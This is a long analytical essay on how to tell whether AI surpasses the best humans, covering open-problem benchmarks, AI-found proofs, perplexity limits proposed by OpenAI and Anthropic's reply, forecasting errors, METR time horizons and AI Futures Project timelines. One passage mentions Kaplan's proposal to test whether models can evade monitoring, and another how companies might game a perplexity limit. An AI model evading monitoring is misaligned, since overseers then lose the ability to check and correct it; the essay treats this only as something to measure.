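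A test can still measure ability beyond that of any one of its writers. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, and probably none of them could answer more than a small part of it. A model with a high score has surpassed every individual in the range of expert questions it can answer, even if each contributor still knows their own field better. Writers can also set some questions they couldn't solve themselves. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes and ask for the factors, which nobody could find in practice. But this only works when it is easier to build a question from a known answer than to work out the answer from the question, so such questions tend to test a narrow kind of search.

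The human baseline has a different weakness, because it may not include the best people. Suppose a model beats all 100 specialists randomly sampled from a field of 10,000. If 3% of the field were better than the model, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the tester can't confidently rule out that almost 300 people are better. To be 95% sure that nobody is, the tester would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000.

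In chess, open tournaments identify the best player, so Deep Blue only had to beat one person. Few fields rank their members so well. Test conditions matter too, since a specialist who can't solve a problem in an hour may solve it with a month and a library.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A tester can avoid both difficulties by asking for something no human has done. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to *FrontierMath*, each problem comes with a verifier, a program written to check proposed solutions to that problem.

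One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. In a four-by-four example, the rows are + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +, and any two match in two places. A program can check a grid of order 668 in moments by confirming that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows matches in 334 places. Finding such a grid is much harder, because there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill it in.

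Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reviews all the problems, and the mathematicians who contribute them write the verifiers. Burnham says the hard part is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. An editorial board of mathematicians helps choose the problems, and Epoch sorts them by how significant a solution would be. One board member, Thomas Bloom, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that every problem is reasonably difficult and interests at least some mathematicians. He admits that this sounds like a low bar, but says mathematicians' tastes differ too much for a higher one.

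A problem's significance matters because unsolved problems aren't always hard. When AI systems began to solve problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it was often unclear how seriously anyone had tried to solve them before.

Epoch gives each model four attempts at a problem. Models can write up to a million tokens per attempt, run code and search the web. If the verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch adds it to the main chart, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

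The first problem AI solved from the list was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had tried several more times to prove it and rated it "Moderately Interesting". He expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal.

Epoch expanded the benchmark to 50 problems in July 2026. In August it marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. The label is provisional because the people may have supplied some of the main ideas. A day earlier, Epoch had marked a problem about M23, a group of about ten million symmetries, as solved by humans. The solvers had used AI, and one said that drawing a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning would probably be impossible.

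By September there were several such cases, and Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories, which is reasonable for tracking what AI makes possible. But a joint solution shows that people can do more with AI than without it, which doesn't mean that AI surpasses people.

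Between March and September, Epoch also removed five problems. Two had verifiers that would have missed some correct solutions, and two turned out not to be important enough. Epoch removed the fifth because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. A low score on open problems can therefore reflect faults in the benchmark as well as the limits of AI.

OpenAI is so far the only company to have bought access to the verifiers. The problems are unsolved, so this access doesn't give OpenAI the answers, as buying the answer key to an ordinary exam would. If OpenAI trained a model on one problem until it found a solution, the solution would still be new to mathematicians, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could solve other problems.

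### A test that people fail by design

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that models had failed. A benchmark of open problems has the opposite bias, because it contains only problems that people have failed to solve.

Suppose mathematicians can solve 600 of 1,000 problems and an AI can solve 300, and that whether one can solve a problem is independent of whether the other can. The AI will then solve about 120 of the 400 problems that the mathematicians can't. On a benchmark made of those 400, the AI would score 30% and the mathematicians 0%, although the AI solves half as many problems overall.

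This example shows that solving open problems proves AI can do some things no human has done, but not that it is the better mathematician. Today's models differ from the example because they are also very strong on problems that people can solve.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Most famous conjectures need a proof, which Epoch's kind of verifier usually can't check but a proof assistant such as Lean can. In Lean, the author writes each step as code, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, but they can do this by reading the definitions, without reading the proof.

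On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture until 2025. The proof of local smoothing was formalized in Lean a day after its discovery, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

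The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely a known formula estimates the number of primes below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

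Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main library of mathematics endorsed the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement, which expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that in late November mathematicians were still waiting for a complete explanation that people could read.

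On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves the points of a space according to a linear rule, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space inside it whose points always stay within it. When a globe spins, for instance, points on its axis stay on the axis. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) has a nontrivial invariant subspace. The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

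### What the proofs are evidence of

A human baseline isn't necessary to judge these results. Able mathematicians had worked on the problems for decades without success, so each proof is better than anything people had managed on that problem. Models can't have memorised the solutions either, because none existed. AI can now produce superhuman results on well-defined mathematical problems.

The evidence that AI worked alone varies by result. OpenAI attributes the local smoothing proof to its models, and an Anthropic model found the counterexample for invariant subspaces. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof there shows what a strong mathematician and Claude can do together.

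All three results are in mathematics, and people had chosen the problems long before. Companies also announce their successes more readily than their failures, so outsiders don't know how many other famous problems the models tried. In June 2026, even Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts at its open problems. A list of problems fixed in advance, with every attempt reported, would give a much better idea of how often AI succeeds.

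A correct proof may also contain no new ideas. In August, Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that, as he understood mathematicians' views, AI's insights so far were the kind people regularly have. The autumn proofs may have changed that, but Lean only confirms that an argument is valid, and 17 million lines of code are hard to search for new ideas. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the Riemann proof unreadable to humans.

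The proofs also don't show good judgement about questions that no program can check. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance at choosing the better of two research proposals in the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The two companies' models may differ, but no one could have predicted either result from the other. Many leading mathematicians also object to treating famous problems as targets.

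### Tasks with no top score

An optimisation task can show how far AI is ahead, whereas a proof either works or doesn't. Epoch AI gives three examples of such tasks. In AlgoTune, models try to make numerical programs run faster. In ALE-Bench, they write solvers for problems with many constraints, and in PostTrainBench, they try to improve other language models through further training. Even if these benchmarks have a human baseline, they can still separate models that have passed it.

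Suppose a courier company's best planner finds a 410-kilometre route through 60 towns. One AI finds a route of 400 kilometres and another finds one of 395. Both beat the planner, and the test still shows which AI did better. But if the shortest possible route is 394 kilometres, no system, however intelligent, could beat the planner by more than 4%. An AI may therefore have only a small lead because the task leaves little room for improvement, even if the AI is much more capable than the planner.

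The result also depends on how much effort each side made. AI can often improve a solution by searching for longer, although Burnham notes that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best. If ten times as much computing saves five kilometres, saving the next five would take a hundred times the original amount. A fair report has to give the amount of computing used as well as the score.

Beating a human-written program is more impressive when people have put a lot of work into it. Tom Adamczewski, Burnham's colleague, suggests asking AI to speed up widely used software that people have already tried hard to improve. One of his examples is the compiler for Rust, a programming language whose users often complain about slow compiling. A faster compiler would improve on years of work by specialists, and programmers could use it immediately.

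### Letting existing judges decide

Most work has neither a verifier nor a natural score, but people often have an established way of judging it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked Google's solutions without knowing whose they were, and the solutions earned a gold medal. Burnham says that at least two judges mark every solution. They start from detailed rules, revise them when unexpected arguments appear, and discuss the marks with others. A benchmark designer would struggle to build such a process from scratch.

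A gold medal can't show that AI surpasses every human, because the contest is for school pupils, its problems have known solutions and its scores have a maximum. But other institutions judge work done by the best adults. Burnham suggests submitting AI's work to the competition for best paper at a machine-learning conference, to law reviews and to short-story contests. Adamczewski thinks that academic reviewers might spend 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on AI-written papers, perhaps paid by AI companies. Many fields are short of reviewers, so a large number of AI submissions would do harm unless the organisers agreed to them and set a limit.

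This approach depends on judges recognising work better than their own, which they often can. A mathematician may follow a proof they could never have found, and a poor chess player can see who won. Recognising such work is harder in history or law, where judges might mistake a brilliant argument for an error, or a merely persuasive one for a brilliant one. A prize committee also compares only that year's entries, so winning once doesn't show that an author is better than every other living writer.

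### Perplexity

OpenAI recently proposed a yardstick that needs neither judges nor an exam. Before a language model learns to solve problems, it learns to predict text, one token at a time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text and calculates

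loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = exp(loss)

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probabilities are 0.5 for one token and 0.125 for the next, the average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better.

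In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a program to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space by using short codes for the tokens it expects.

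Human ability doesn't limit this measure, even though people wrote the text. A writer knows what they mean to say next, but a predictor has to work it out, so predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Prediction still has a limit, because no one can predict a randomly chosen password. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss could go.

OpenAI published the losses on a fixed sample of its own code for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. It uses private code because models can't have learned it from the web. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

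Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 69.3, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 2, and the one that divides it into 80 has a perplexity of 2.4. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the same number of tokens for both models.

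Perplexity can also favour a model that is right less often. Suppose there are only two possible tokens each time. Over ten tokens, model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.001 once, for a perplexity of 2.2. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 seven times and 0.4 three times, for a perplexity of 1.9. A's first choice is right 90% of the time and B's only 70%, but B has the better (lower) perplexity because A gave the correct token such a low probability the one time it was wrong.

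A loss of 0.9 doesn't translate into a level of human ability. Researchers have to test separately what models with that loss can do. A falling loss can show that models are still improving at prediction, but not that they have passed the best human at medicine or law.

### A proposed limit on superintelligence

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI's behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

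Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises Altman and Brockman's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where it should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

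The proposal compares AI's ability with people's, but perplexity has no human reference point, so developers would need other tests to decide which loss is too low. Perplexity can also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, in OpenAI's own data, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 despite nearly three years of progress. Almost all of that progress came from training after the prediction stage.

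### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued against relying on loss. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

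| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 was far ahead on the index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss suggests a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum.

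The index favors models trained with reinforcement learning, because it consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, where that training helps most. GPT-4.5 may have been better than o3 at things the index doesn't test. But a limit based on loss alone would still be inadequate, because it needs to control skills like coding.

Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a company builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick, but might miss subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts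 as manipulation if a company changes its tokens or training method for other reasons.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity as part of a wider agreement. They think it would gain time, and that developers could improve the standard later. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit ended. They also think further training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

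Kaplan proposes three measurements instead of a single limit on loss: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders can't otherwise test unreleased models. His figures are a good reason to measure finished models, but an index built from benchmarks has all their problems.

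### Could one test settle the question?

When asked on Epoch AI's podcast whether a benchmark for AGI could exist, Adamczewski said he doesn't find the term "AGI" very useful. AI's abilities are uneven, and AI could transform the economy before it can do everything people can. He would rather decide which abilities matter most and test those.

Burnham thinks that someone could combine many benchmarks into one test, at great expense. To show superintelligence, each part would also have to measure performance beyond that of the best humans. Proof checkers can do this for mathematics and speed can do it for programming, but nobody has a comparable measure for diplomacy or for choosing which diseases to study first. The test would therefore provide the weakest evidence of superintelligence in the fields where people most need good judgement.

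A shorter test might be enough if success at one task were strong evidence of success at others, as it often is for people. Burnham mentions the idea of giving an AI the latest popular video game, which it can't have practised. Adamczewski doubts the result would show much about how the AI would do as a temporary office worker, because it might be good at learning games and little else.

Burnham proposes keeping two very different benchmarks secret, for instance one of dull office work and one of video games, and seeing whether models improve on both at the same time. Simultaneous improvement would be better evidence of general ability than either score alone. But he concedes that a developer might happen to have bought training tasks that closely resemble one of the hidden tests. An auditor would need to inspect the developer's training data to rule that out.

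## How have benchmark scores misled forecasts?

A trend in benchmark scores might show roughly when AI will surpass every human, though no single test can show that it has. Forecasters who rely on such trends have often underestimated how fast scores would rise, and have overestimated what higher scores would bring, as Tom Adamczewski did with GPQA.

### Why percentages extrapolate badly

Suppose each new model from a company is two units more capable than the last, and the series runs from 5 units below a test's difficulty to 5 above it. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, the models score as follows:

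| Model | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 22 |
| 4 | +1 | 73% | 46 |
| 5 | +3 | 95% | 22 |
| 6 | +5 | 99.3% | 4 |

A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores will expect about 9% from the third model, which gets 27%. A line through the third and fourth scores gives an impossible 119% for the fifth. Someone who looks only at the last two models may conclude that progress has stalled, even though capability grew by the same amount with each model. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months has this shape, but better harnesses also contributed.

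The usual remedy is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the scores in the table back into equal steps. But this works poorly near the ends of the scale. On a 198-question test, going from one correct answer to two raises the log-odds by 0.7, a third of the step between models, and one lucky guess could produce that increase.

### What happened when people scored the forecasts

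In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The median forecast was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva, released just before the deadline, scored 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but slightly overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

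The S-shaped curve explains only part of the error on MATH. The forecasters expected scores to rise by 0.7 in log-odds, but they rose by 2.6, nearly four times as much. A better formula couldn't have prevented the error, because MATH was only a few months old and had no trend to extend.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. When the institute checked the results in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. The specialists had given an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three about benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters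 9.7%.

An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so the medal alone doesn't discredit the superforecasters. Their errors in the same direction on several questions are stronger evidence against them. But these errors are related, since anyone who failed to foresee reasoning models would have got most of the mathematics questions wrong.

The forecasting site Metaculus tried to predict a broader milestone. In 2020 it asked when the first "weakly general" AI would appear, and defined this as one system that could do four things:

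- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college-admission exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

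In the spring of 2022, as large language models improved, the median forecast fell from the early 2040s to about 2028. Yet the question was still open in 2025, when chatbots could already do far more than it was probably meant to require. Forecasters had to predict whether anyone would run the question's particular tests, as well as how fast AI would improve. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, nobody can easily count the SAT exams in a training set taken from the web, and developers had little reason to make a chatbot play a 1984 video game.

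### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters turned from percentages to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of the people who succeed as the task's length. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. Gregory Lewis gives the formula in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, and it can be written as

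chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and α determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours but an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

METR plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale. From 2019 to 2025 the points lay close to a straight line, with the longest horizon doubling about every seven months. The measure became central to forecasts because this trend was long and regular, and because employers already measure work in hours. If someone could work out the length of task an AI must complete to replace a programmer, they could use the trend to predict when that would happen.

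That date depends heavily on details of the measurement. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models themselves were the same. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. The three growth rates below all come from METR's own figures:

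| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Simply starting the line a year later brings the forecast forward by seven months.

The task lengths are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take people at least eight hours, it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for such gaps in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the 131-day rate, that moves a forecast by about five months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to better programmers,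 a potentially more serious problem that ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Another re-analysis suggests that each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in that period may have occurred because the longer tasks were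 barely harder.

### How the tasks ran out

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how long the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24 because progress seemed to have sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low, and raised it to over 100 hours.

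The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, the data could hardly determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In August, Epoch AI described the measure as saturated.

Longer tasks might not fully solve the problem. Cotra points out that a programmer can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job with ten colleagues, but a team can divide most year-long projects into smaller pieces, just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is really a hundred very short tasks. If most large projects can be divided this way, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could, with good records and a way to divide the work, make progress on projects of almost any length. A small gain in ability would then increase its time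 horizon sharply. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because even well-organised projects benefit when everyone understands the whole. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team instead of one person.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had included much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring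 philosophical arguments. The earlier trend came almost entirely from tasks with checkable results, so it gave forecasters little information about work that requires judgement.

### An axis without a unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon, yet a chart of the index suggests steady improvement while a chart of the horizon in hours suggests an explosion. Lewis shows that on METR's tasks, a gain of about six percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, so the same progress forms a nearly straight line when plotted as scores and an upward curve when plotted as hours.

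Treating ability as proportional to a model's time horizon leads to odd conclusions. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months later. On that assumption, AI progressed more between these two models than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suspects that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs may rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. For example, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks from METR's codebase, but few people would call the engineers ten times as capable. On this view, an AI that improves steadily will show exponentially growing horizons.

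Measuring task length in hours is still useful for predicting which of METR's tasks a model will be able to complete next year. But if someone infers from the curve that AI in general is accelerating, that conclusion depends on the choice of axis.

A sudden bend in a trend is better evidence than the trend's overall shape, but the tests can also cause a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four metrics and found that progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on work under such tight limits.

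Lewis offers a different explanation. In 2024 designers also began to release many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. These newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones in the ECI. Adding them may have shifted the index towards measuring something slightly different that was improving faster. METR's collection similarly joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. Both measures may therefore show an acceleration in 2024 because they share a flaw. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and both explanations can be partly right.

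### How the AI Futures Project gets from progress to dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then advances to superintelligence within a year. Its forecasts show how many assumptions are needed to turn a measurement into a predicted date.

The group's original model projected "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. It then used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute would be needed for an "Automated Coder", a system that would make an AI company rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any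 finite horizon would be enough. According to Lewis, the group has extrapolated the 80% horizon to anywhere between about 3 and 125 years. Those ends are more than five doublings apart, which would take almost two years at one doubling every 131 days.

Lifland and colleagues therefore began to prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate from how fast the remainder doubles. If uplift is 1.5 now and the remainder doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 in six months, 3 in a year and 5 in eighteen months. This method avoids the question of which horizon is long enough, but it relies on estimates of how much AI helps, which the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged.

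Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced more slowly than the scenario predicted, at about 65% of its pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. Researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

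### The November update

The largest change came after METR studied Anthropic with access to internal data. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was the main evidence for the new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (two to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

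They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
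| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it assumes that automation will speed up progress further. The date moves later when the group also requires the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

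Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress would require far more than twice as much research labour. Suppose progress used to come equally from more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and their effects multiply, output grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain needs nine times as much labour. Cotra's range at this stage is 4 to 9. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

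Each step is reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If methods had improved only twice as fast, which Cotra also considers plausible, the same calculation would give 4 instead of 9. The match with the staff's own reports isn't strong confirmation, because programmers have judged such things poorly before.

### Is AI really causing the speed-up?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The overall ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, which were the first to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trend for Anthropic's models did not steepen until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. No company has sped up twice, so Anthropic's jump may be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later.

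This explanation fits the public data well, but METR saw much more than the public data, and outsiders can't check the rest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra says the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up.

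The next year should help settle the dispute. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should keep rising at its new rate or slow down. If AI is speeding up its own development, the index should start rising faster again in 2027 without a new training method to explain it.

The agreement among the methods in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, so a mistake in interpreting that company would affect them together. When the full model matches METR's estimate, it usually implies that AI's research taste in September already equalled a median researcher's. That fits poorly with the newest models' chance-level results on TASTE, a small test but more direct evidence about judgement.

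### Falling loss

METR found that OpenAI's loss from pretraining (the text-prediction stage) has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, which seems to support the faster forecasts. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published values. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. These rates correspond to yearly perplexity improvements of 2% and 14%. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI.

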